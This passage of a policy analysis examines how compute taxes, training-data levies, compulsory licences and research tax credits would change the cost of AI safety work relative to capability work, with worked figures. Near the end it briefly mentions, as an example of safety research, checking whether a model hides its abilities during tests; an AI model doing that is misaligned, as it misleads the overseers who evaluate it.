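The US federal government lets companies deduct the full price of equipment such as chips in the first year. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, writes that the 2025 tax law gave short-lived equipment the same tax treatment as wages. In the earlier example of chips written off over five years, the delay cost the buyer about 3.3% of the price at a 20% tax rate. At the US rate of 21%, returning to a five-year write-off would work like a levy of about 3.5% on chips.

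Muresianu sees the present treatment as neutral and opposes special taxes on AI, partly because tariffs on machinery slowed US growth in the 1890s. Muresianu would tax AI companies through the ordinary corporate tax, with full deductions for both equipment and labour. This tax would fall mainly on unusually high profits and, by the arithmetic in the earlier sections, would leave the relative cost of safety work unchanged.

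In a letter to the White House in late 2025, OpenAI proposed extending a 35% tax credit for the chip industry to AI data centres, server makers and parts for the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If a data centre's buildings and equipment made up 60% of the price of compute, a 35% credit covering both would cut that price by 21%, provided the operator passed on the whole saving.

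With the compute shares from the earlier example, safety work would then cost 12.6% less and capability work 18.9% less. A safety team with a fixed budget could do about 14% more work, but safety work would become nearly 8% more expensive relative to capability work. This shift is almost three times as large as the opposite shift from a 10% levy. Repealing the credit would reverse both effects.

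## Levies on training data

Developers train models largely on work that other people wrote, drew or recorded, often without paying for it. A levy on this data would mostly affect pre-training, which uses far more text than any later stage. Faivre and Cen put the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, at about 240 billion tokens, and for Meta's more recent Llama 3 at 15 trillion. A safety team may need only a few thousand examples, which it often commissions itself.

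### What a data levy could charge for

A government could charge a developer for each protected work it copies or each piece of data it trains on, take a share of the developer's revenue, or put a levy on the devices used for copying.

Charging for each work requires knowing which works a developer used. Faivre and Cen consider the harm to creators harder to measure than a data centre's electricity or water use, because no meter shows how much creative work went into a model or how much income each creator lost. They suggest taxing something easier to observe, such as the number of non-synthetic training samples or the profits from the model. A tax on profits raises money but may do little to change how companies treat data. Under a tax on samples, a company could owe less by joining short documents together, because a sample can be a sentence or a whole novel.

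Many European countries let people copy music and films for private use, and have long charged a small levy on products that can store the copies, such as phones and blank discs. Collecting societies share the money among creators. Nobody records what each buyer copies, so people who copy nothing also pay. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries could not apply the levy indiscriminately to equipment that businesses buy for uses clearly unrelated to private copying.

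The closest equivalent for AI would be a fixed charge on each GPU or a fee on cloud computing. Either would be a compute tax, because the amount would depend on the chips, not the data. A lab studying a model's internals would pay as much per chip as a developer training on millions of books, unless the law exempted the lab, as the European court exempted some business equipment.

Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a levy on AI output in 2023. Companies whose systems can replace human writing, art or music would pay collecting societies, which would use the money for social and cultural funds that support human authors. Nobody would have to trace the training data. A safety team that generated a million test answers might owe the levy if the law charged for all output, but not if it charged only for output that the company sold.

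### A tax or a licence fee

The OECD defines taxes as compulsory, "unrequited" payments to government, meaning the payer gets nothing specific in return. A *compulsory licence* lets a developer use protected works by paying their owners a price set by law, and the owners cannot refuse permission.

A licence fee takes as much from a developer as a tax of the same size, but the licence also protects the developer from lawsuits. If a developer expected to pay $30 million in damages for using a set of works, a $20 million licence would save it $10 million. But if the training were already lawful without a licence, the developer would be paying for something it could do for free, and the fee would be close to a tax.

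### India's proposed compulsory licence

In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a plan called "One Nation, One License, One Payment". Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) calls it probably the most comprehensive attempt by a government to set up payment for AI training. Under the plan, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not opt out.

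In return, developers would pay a fixed percentage of their global gross revenue into a central pool, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025). They would owe nothing until they commercialised the model. The plan does not name a percentage. A government-appointed committee would set it, subject to possible court review, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026).

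This fee would work much like the turnover tax described earlier, so a safety project that brought in no revenue would not increase the fee. A university that trained a model only to study it would owe nothing.

Bose (2026) reports in *Sovereign AI vs. global giants* that the committee also recommended retroactive royalties on models that are already commercially successful. A royalty on past sales would not change the cost of new projects. Bose also reports a concern that the plan could favour global companies over Indian laboratories.

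According to Mondaq's *Exploring the DPIIT's Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, the committee rejected voluntary collective licensing because collecting societies could demand excessive royalties or refuse a licence, which would make it hard for start-ups to enter the market. A small safety group would be in an equally weak position. Takshashila's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), a critique by an Indian policy institute, objects that a single compulsory channel would prevent competition between companies that collect data from its owners and license it to developers.

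The money might not reach creators either. The central body would pass it to collecting societies, and BananaIP's *Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India* points out that authors in a field without a working society might receive nothing. Critics quoted in Business Standard's *India's Bold Proposal on AI & Copyright* call the fee a "tax on innovation".

The plan has stalled. By October the government had not issued a final version, and three committee members told the Hindustan Times that month that the committee had not met since June 2026. In July the Delhi High Court found in an interim order that OpenAI's use of a news agency's articles for training appeared to be fair dealing, which needs no permission. The agency has appealed. If the ruling stands and parliament doesn't change the law, Indian developers would have little reason to want a licence.

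### The European Parliament's preference for negotiation

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Members passed this non-binding resolution in March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. They want creators to remain free to refuse a licence and to set their own price, and they ask the European Commission to help each sector set up voluntary collective licences. They oppose letting developers pay a flat rate for a global licence. They also ask the Commission to look for a way to pay creators for past uses, but do not suggest an amount.

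A negotiated licence can limit research more than a levy does, because the owner can refuse to license the data at any price. For example, a company that wanted to train a detector of false news on newspaper articles might find that the main publishers would not license them.

In the resolution, Parliament asks the Commission not to restrict scientific research, education or non-commercial innovation. The EU's 2019 copyright directive already lets research organisations copy works for automated analysis without the owners' permission, provided they have lawful access. But Parliament notes that lawful access excludes pirated copies. A university might therefore be unable to copy a collection that contained pirated books, even just to check them for dangerous instructions.

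The European Parliament would apply EU copyright law to every model offered in Europe, wherever it was trained, so developers could not avoid the cost by training abroad. Industry representatives told Brussels Signal that the stricter rules could place crippling burdens on European developers.

### Which work would pay

No country appears to charge AI developers for training data in any of these ways, so nobody has observed the effect on research. Any estimate must rely on how safety work and capability work each use data.

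Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and has $1 billion in annual revenue. A government could raise $15 million from it by charging $1 per million training tokens, 1.5% of revenue, or a single fee for copying the whole *corpus*, the body of text used for training. The table applies these invented rates to other projects too.

| Project | Charge per token | Charge on revenue | Fee for copying the corpus |
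|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pre-trains its model | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| It trains a second model on the same corpus | $15 million more | Nothing unless sales rise | Nothing more |
| Its safety team trains a model on 100,000 rated answers of 500 tokens each | $50 | Nothing | Nothing |
| A university trains a model on 240 billion tokens from the corpus | $240,000 | Nothing | $15 million |
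| A charity copies the corpus to search it for dangerous content | Nothing | Nothing | $15 million |

The charge per token raises the cost of pre-training but barely affects the safety team. If the team spent $1 million on people to rate the answers, the $50 would add 0.005%. The compute-share formula, applied to data instead of compute, implies that this kind of safety work would become cheaper relative to pre-training. But a capability team that used 100,000 rated answers to make the model better at programming would also owe only $50. The charge therefore favours later stages of training over pre-training, whatever their purpose. Prompts that researchers use only to test a model are not training data, so the charge would not apply to them.

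As Faivre and Cen warn, a levy on all training could also discourage companies from adapting models, because they could avoid the levy by using models unchanged. Some adaptation makes models safer. For instance, a hospital might train a chatbot to refer questions about drug doses to a nurse. A charge per token would add almost nothing to the hospital's costs, but a fixed fee for each training run might deter it from doing the training.

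A fixed fee is hardest on small groups. The $15 million fee in the table is 1.5% of the developer's revenue, but it could exceed the whole budget of the university laboratory or the charity. Neither would owe anything under a charge that rises with sales.

### Synthetic data

A levy on human-made data gives developers a reason to use text written by models. Suppose a million tokens of human text cost 50 cents to collect and clean, and a million synthetic tokens cost $1 to generate. A levy of $1 per million tokens on human text alone would raise its cost to $1.50, making synthetic text cheaper.

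If the developer replaced 5 of its 15 trillion tokens, it would owe $5 million less in tax and spend $2.5 million more on producing its data, mostly on compute. As with the drug company that replaced taxed computing with technicians, the developer would save money while the economy used more resources. A charge on revenue does not cause this, because the developer owes the same amount whatever it trains on.

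Developers already use synthetic data even without a levy on human text. Much of phi-4's training text, for example, was synthetic. Nobody has measured how much more synthetic data developers would use if human text were taxed. The European Parliament considers human-made data essential for high-quality and trustworthy output. If the Parliament is right, developers could replace only part of their human text before their models got worse.

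The effect on safety could be good or bad. A developer can instruct a model to leave dangerous details out of the training text it writes, which is easier than finding them in a copy of the web. But a new model trained on that text may learn the errors and unwanted behaviors of the model that wrote it, and safety researchers would then have to test for them.

Tax officials would also have to decide what counts as synthetic. A developer could have a model rewrite every newspaper article in its corpus and then claim the corpus had no human-made samples, even though the text still came from journalists' work.

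### Filtering and auditing a corpus

Some safety work needs the same data as pre-training. Developers can remove instructions for making weapons from a corpus before training, and outside researchers can search it for dangerous material or for the questions used to test the model.

A levy's effect on filtering depends on whether it applies to copying or to training. A filter has to read a document before rejecting it, so a developer that pays for each copy also pays for the documents it discards. If it pays only for the tokens it trains on, removing 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus saves $150,000 at the earlier rate, which could cover part of the cost of the filter. But removing harmless text would save just as much per token, so the levy would encourage developers to discard whatever was least useful to them.

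Outside auditors would have more trouble with a charge on copies. If the charge were 10 cents per work, copying a corpus of 100 million works would cost an auditor $10 million. A random sample of 100,000 works would cost $10,000 and would be enough to estimate how much of the corpus is medical text, for example. But if 50 works in the corpus contained dangerous instructions, the sample would have about a 95% chance of missing all of them. The auditor could avoid the charge by searching the corpus on the developer's computers, but would then need the developer's permission.

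A compulsory licence might not cover such an audit either. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* describes India's licence as one for using works to train AI systems, and an auditor who searches a corpus isn't training one. BananaIP, though, describes the licence as covering training "and related activities", which might include an audit.

### Credits for paying creators or disclosing sources

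Faivre and Cen suggest reducing the tax for companies that compensate creators or disclose where their data came from. A credit based on the total amount paid would encourage a few large deals with publishers, while one based on the number of creators paid would encourage many small payments. Neither design would give a company much reason to do more safety work.

A credit for disclosing training data could help safety researchers more directly. If they knew what a model had trained on, they could check whether it scored well on a safety test only because it had already seen the questions. The credit would have to be worth more to the company than the cost of listing its data plus any advantage it lost by revealing the list to rivals.

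The European Parliament instead wants to require developers to list every copyrighted work they used, and wants courts to presume that developers who fail to do so used the works in question. It also rejects the argument that such a list is a trade secret. But a list of copyrighted works would omit some material that matters to safety researchers, such as dangerous instructions in an old chemistry manual whose copyright has expired.

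## Tax credits, exemptions and earmarked revenue for safety work

A government can make safety work cheaper relative to capability work by giving it a tax credit, exempting it from a levy, or spending a levy's revenue on it. A $100 credit saves a profitable company $100, while a $100 deduction saves it only $21 at the US corporate tax rate of 21%. The United States already gives companies both credits and deductions for research, whether or not the research improves safety.

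### What US law already pays for

*Domestic research or experimental expenditures* (2025), section 174A of the U.S. Code, lets a company deduct the full cost of U.S. research in the year it pays for it. Congress added the section in July 2025. Companies had been required to capitalise these costs since 2022, which delayed their deductions, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025). They must still capitalise the cost of research abroad under section 174, *Amortization of research and experimental expenditures*. The law therefore distinguishes between research projects by place, so a company can immediately deduct the cost of training a larger model in California but must spread out the deduction for studying model deception in London.

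The research credit in section 41, *Credit for increasing research activities*, is worth 20% of the amount by which a company's research spending exceeds a base. A company can instead choose a 14% credit on spending above half its average for the previous three years. Both credits are worth less than these rates suggest. The base for the 20% credit cannot be less than half of current spending, and nearly all companies are at that limit, so the credit usually comes to 10% of research spending. With the 14% credit, an extra $100 of research earns $14 now but raises the base for the next three years, which costs the company $2.33 of credit in each. At 10% interest, the credit on that $100 is worth about $8.20. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) puts the average across both versions at 8.2%, and finds the credit no better than a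 flat one at rewarding additional research.

The credit covers wages, supplies and some payments to others, but generally not equipment, so a developer that owns its chips gets no credit for them. In the earlier example, wages made up 40% of the cost of the safety project and 10% of the cost of the capability project. An 8% credit on wages alone lowers the cost of the safety project by 3.2% and that of the capability project by 0.8%, which makes safety work about 2.4% cheaper relative to capability work. A 10% compute levy had almost the same effect on relative cost, but it made both projects more expensive.

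The rules give less credit for outside testing. Under the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a Treasury regulation from 1989, a company can count all of its own researchers' wages but only 65% of what it pays an outside firm for research. The outside firm can't claim the credit if it keeps no substantial rights in the work. A charity can't claim it either, because the research has to be part of a trade or business.

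### The dispute over rented computers

Section 41 also covers payments to another person for "the right to use computers" in research (U.S. Code, 2018). The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* recounts that Congress kept this clause in 1986 to help small businesses that could not afford a computer. The 1989 regulation added three conditions. Someone else must own and operate the computer, it must be off the company's premises, and the company must not be its "primary user".

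These conditions suited *time-sharing*, in which many customers used one mainframe from their own terminals. Cloud computing is similar in principle, but a company training a large model often reserves thousands of chips for months, partly for security, and might then be the primary user of each chip. Neither the statute nor the regulation defines "primary" or "computer", and "computer" could mean a chip, a server or a whole data centre.

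OpenAI asked the Treasury in June 2026 to modernise the R&D credit rule. The law professor Andrew Leahey supported the request in *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). He thinks the rule exists to stop companies from renting their own computers back to themselves. Under his proposal, the tax authority would presume that a customer is buying a service if the provider owns, runs and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the customer's premises and bears the risks of ownership. The authority could still deny the credit if, for example, the customer would lose money when the chips fell in value.

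If all rented compute qualified, an 8% credit would lower the cost of both projects in the example by 8%, and safety work would lose its 2.4% advantage. Most of the money would also go to capability work. An 8% credit on the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025 would be about $330 million. If safety work used 6% of that compute, as it did in the company's sample week a year later, it would receive about $20 million of the credit.

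### A 25% credit for safety research

In 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a separate credit in *AI Security Tax Incentive*. The credit would equal 25% of spending in eight areas: security, alignment, safety (meaning robustness and fail-safes), transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with redactions where necessary, and maintain a public policy on how it handles dangerous capabilities. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

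The group lobbied Republicans to include it in that year's budget reconciliation package. Axios reported that Republicans would probably accept incentives more readily than rules, because they had almost no interest in regulating AI. The package became law in July 2025 and restored the immediate deduction for research, but its changes to section 41 did not add a safety credit.

The eight areas are broader than safety work as defined here. A company that studied how programmers work with its coding assistant could plausibly claim the credit under the area of collaboration between people and AI, even if it aimed to sell more subscriptions. Publication would give outsiders some way to check what work the credit had funded, and would make public some of the internal testing that companies now have no duty to disclose.

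It is unclear how much the proposal would save a developer. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research, and calls 25% of the research spending, or $10 million, the "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income. At a 21% tax rate, exempting $10 million of income would save $2.1 million, or about 5% of the research spending, whereas an ordinary 25% credit would save the full $10 million.

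### The trouble with rewarding increases

Governments limit credits to increases in spending to avoid paying for research that companies would have done anyway. The simplest version compares each year's spending with the previous year's. If a company permanently raises its annual safety spending by $1, a 25% credit on the increase pays $0.25 in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the higher level becomes the new base. At 10% interest, the extra spending has a present value of $11, so the credit covers about 2.3% of it.

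Such a credit would reward uneven spending. A company that alternated between spending 80 and 120 a year would receive 10 every other year for its increase of 40, while one that spent 100 every year would receive nothing.

Haykel's formula avoids this problem because it applies the 25% to all qualifying spending and requires an increase over the previous year only as a condition for claiming. That condition creates a cliff, like the minimum research spending in China's InnoCom programme. If the developer in the example had spent $39.9 million the year before, the last $100,000 would qualify it for the entire benefit. A large increase in one year could also reduce a company's total credit. A company that spent 100, then 150, then 120 would earn a credit of 37.5 in the second year and none in the third. If it spent 135 and 136 in those two years instead, it would earn 67.75 in total for almost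 the same amount of research.

The condition would hardly constrain a developer growing as fast as OpenAI. Its safety budget would easily qualify if it grew at the same rate as the company, and would still qualify if it grew by 10% while capability spending tripled.

A better base might be a share of the company's own research spending. Suppose the credit applied only to safety spending above 6% of the total. A company with a research budget of 1,000 that raised its safety spending from 60 to 100 would earn 25% of the extra 40, or 10, every year it stayed there. A company that grew but kept safety work at 6% of its research spending would earn nothing. Each extra 100 of capability work would raise the base by 6 and cut the credit by 1.5, so the credit would act as a 1.5% levy on capability work for companies that claimed it. Section 41 contains a distant precedent, since the base for its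 20% credit depends on the ratio of a company's past research to its sales.

### Credits on the model of orphan drugs

In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. They think this suits a country that sees AI as a race and fears that regulation would slow only its own companies. They say AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Anthropic's 6% implies a ratio of about 16 to 1 for its research compute.

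Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their safety credit on the orphan-drug credit, which encourages companies to develop drugs for diseases too rare to be profitable. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft, says the safety credit would cover spending that officials can verify, such as alignment research, tests against attack and interpretability. The comparison is weakest on measurement, because regulators can check the outcome of a drug trial, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether alignment research has worked. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept this, but argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work in the meantime. They would start with broad categories and refine them.

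According to a summary of Arbel (2025) in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the draft also proposed deduction rules that favour safety research, such as testing and alignment, over work that only increases capability. The rules could let companies deduct safety research spending immediately but require them to spread deductions for capability research over five years. By the earlier arithmetic for chips, the delay would act like a levy of about 3.5% on capability work. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a LessWrong forum post, considers an extra 50% deduction for safety researchers' salaries. At a 21% tax rate, this would be worth 10.5% of each salary, but the post concludes that the idea has more problems than benefits.

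The plan would also give a tax credit to buyers of AI products that met recognised safety standards, like the credits that buyers of electric cars have received. Companies whose systems caused serious failures would pay a surcharge and return the tax benefits they had received. A company that had claimed 30 a year for five years would therefore have to return 150, while a careless rival that had never claimed would have nothing to return. Deterring the rival would depend mainly on the surcharge.

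### Paying for a credit with a compute tax

A levy and a credit can be combined so that one pays for the other. The company in the four-tax example spent 600 on compute and owed 30 under a 5% compute tax. If 100 of its total spending is safety work, that 30 is enough for a 30% credit on all of it. With the usual compute shares of 60% and 90%, the relative cost of safety work becomes

(1 + 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.30) / (1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.73 / 1.045 ≈ 0.70

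With the levy alone, it would be about 0.99. Nearly all of the change comes from the credit, and the levy mainly raises money. A profit tax that raised the same 30 could fund the same credit without making compute more expensive for a charity that gets no credit.

The first 30 would pay for work the company already does. The amount of extra work depends on how strongly the company responds to the lower cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, older studies found that research spending rises by about 1% when its cost falls by 1%, while recent ones found a rise of 2% to 4%. At those rates, the 27% fall in the cost of safety work would add between 27 and 108 to the original 100. Those studies cover research in general, and nobody has estimated the response for AI safety.

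At the low end, the credit would cost 38 and add 27 of research, or about 1.40 for each extra unit. At the high end, it would cost 62 and add 108, or about 0.60 per unit. The cost per extra unit is 1 when safety research rises by about 1.6% for each 1% fall in its cost. If research responds less than that, the government could buy more of it by paying for it directly. In every case the levy would no longer cover the credit, because it would raise only 31 to 33 unless the company also bought more compute for capability work. The government would have to lower the credit, raise the levy or find the rest of the money elsewhere.

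### Deciding what earns the credit

A generous credit gives companies a strong reason to relabel capability work. A company that reports 100 of capability work as safety work gains 30 under the 30% credit. Under an exemption from a 5% levy, it gains 4.5 if 90 of the 100 is compute. If companies that are caught must repay the 30 and pay a fine of the same size, false claims are still profitable on average unless officials detect at least half of them. Chen and colleagues' findings in China suggest that relabeling is a real danger.

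Supporters of a credit reply that the IRS already judges research claims and could require detailed records and consult technical agencies. But an earlier Congressional Research Service report, *Federal Research Tax Credit*, says critics' complaints about the existing credit include disputes over how the IRS runs it. Narotzki adds that tax officials may need extensive retraining to assess claims about AI. Limiting the credit to developers of the most advanced models would at least keep the number of claimants small.

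Under the existing regulation, an employee's wages count in proportion to the time spent on research, and all of them count if at least 80% of the pay qualifies. A safety credit could use the same method for researchers who divide their week between safety and capability work. However, time records can't be used to separate the two when one experiment serves both purposes.

Lawmakers could deny the credit to any work that also improves capability, the same rule Dean and Larsen would apply when counting compute. This would exclude methods that make a model both safer and more useful, but developers adopt those most readily and have a commercial motive to pay for them. A strict rule would direct the money to work that customers don't reward, such as checking whether a model hides its abilities during tests. Its main drawback is that a company could lose the credit if a safety project unexpectedly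 produced something it could sell.

### Companies and groups that owe no tax

An ordinary credit, like a deduction, is worth little to an organisation with no tax to reduce. Even a profitable company may be unable to use its full credit in one year, because US business credits can cancel only about three-quarters of a large company's tax. After paying the 5% compute tax, the company in the example has a profit of 120 and owes about 25 at the US rate, so it could use only 19 of its credit of 30 that year. It could carry the rest forward for up to 20 years.

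Under the present research credit, a company less than about five years old with sales of no more than $5 million can also use up to $500,000 of credit a year against its payroll tax. A new firm that tests AI models and pays $2 million in research wages could claim 6% of that, or $120,000, in its first year, even if it made no profit.

Haykel suggests making the safety credit refundable, so that the government pays out any part a company can't use, or letting companies sell it. A refundable credit would help loss-making developers immediately, and lawmakers could extend it to charities and universities. However, a company that made a false claim would receive cash even if it owed no tax. A company that sold its credit would probably get less than its full value, and the buyer, which might do no safety work, would keep the difference.

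### Exempting safety compute

An exemption from the levy helps even organisations that owe no profit tax, because the supplier doesn't charge them the levy. But it is far weaker than a credit, since it can save no more than the levy itself. If the company's safety compute were exempt from the 5% tax, the relative cost of safety work would fall to 1 / 1.045, or about 0.96, and the government would lose only 3 in revenue.

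An exemption could apply to certain organisations, such as registered charities and universities, or to individual computing jobs that an auditor had confirmed as safety work. If the audits cost a group $50,000 a year, an exemption from a 5% levy would be worthwhile only if the group spent more than $1 million a year on compute. Small groups would do better with an exemption for the whole organisation, although a university could then use it for capability work too.

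Only a job-by-job exemption would distinguish safety from capability work inside a large developer. A cap would limit abuse. If no more than 10% of a developer's compute could be exempt, the company with 600 of compute could save at most 3, however it labelled its work. Every developer should get the exemption on the same terms, because Jensen and colleagues found that a discount for one rival can make a race more dangerous.

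The table compares the choices for the company in the example and for a charity that does the same kind of safety work, assuming neither changes how much of that work it does.

| Design | Relative cost of the company's safety work | Revenue left from the company | Change in the charity's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% compute tax | 0.99 | 30 | +3% |
| The same tax with safety compute exempt | 0.96 | 27 | None if the exemption includes it |
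| The same tax with a 30% credit | 0.70 | 0 | +3%, or −27% if it can claim the credit as a refund |
| The same tax with the revenue spent on grants | 0.99 | 0 | +3%, but it can apply for a grant |

### Spending the revenue on oversight or grants

*Earmarking* means reserving tax revenue for a particular purpose. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the AI sector could give regulators a steady income. Many proposals for overseeing AI depend on audits and measurements that are still at an early stage, and governments struggle to compete with companies for the people who could develop these methods.

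Oversight costs little compared with what developers spend on chips. A hypothetical agency like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests advanced models, would cost $100 million a year if it had 200 staff at $250,000 each and spent another $50 million on computing. A 0.2% levy on the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026 would pay for it. With the usual compute shares, a levy this small would change the relative cost of safety work by only about 0.06%, so its effect on safety would come almost entirely from what the agency did with the money.

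Income from a compute tax would probably not be steady. It would fall if companies moved their computing abroad or found ways to use less, and an agency that depended on the tax would have a financial interest in the industry's growth. Timing is a greater problem for Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan to fund public safety work with money from unsafe developers, because most of that money would arrive after something had gone wrong. A legislature can also undo an earmark without repealing it, by cutting an agency's general funding by the amount the agency receives from the tax.

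Grants would let the government choose the research, and they reach university groups and charities that a credit usually misses. If the 30 from the compute tax went to outside safety groups, it would fund about 29 of safety work after they paid the tax on their own compute. If the response to the 30% credit were at the low end of the estimates, the credit would add about as much safety work but cost 38. But outside groups can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and Haykel favours a credit for developers partly because they have the best access to the most advanced systems. A government could require developers to give outside researchers access in return for the credit, and use grants to pay those researchers.
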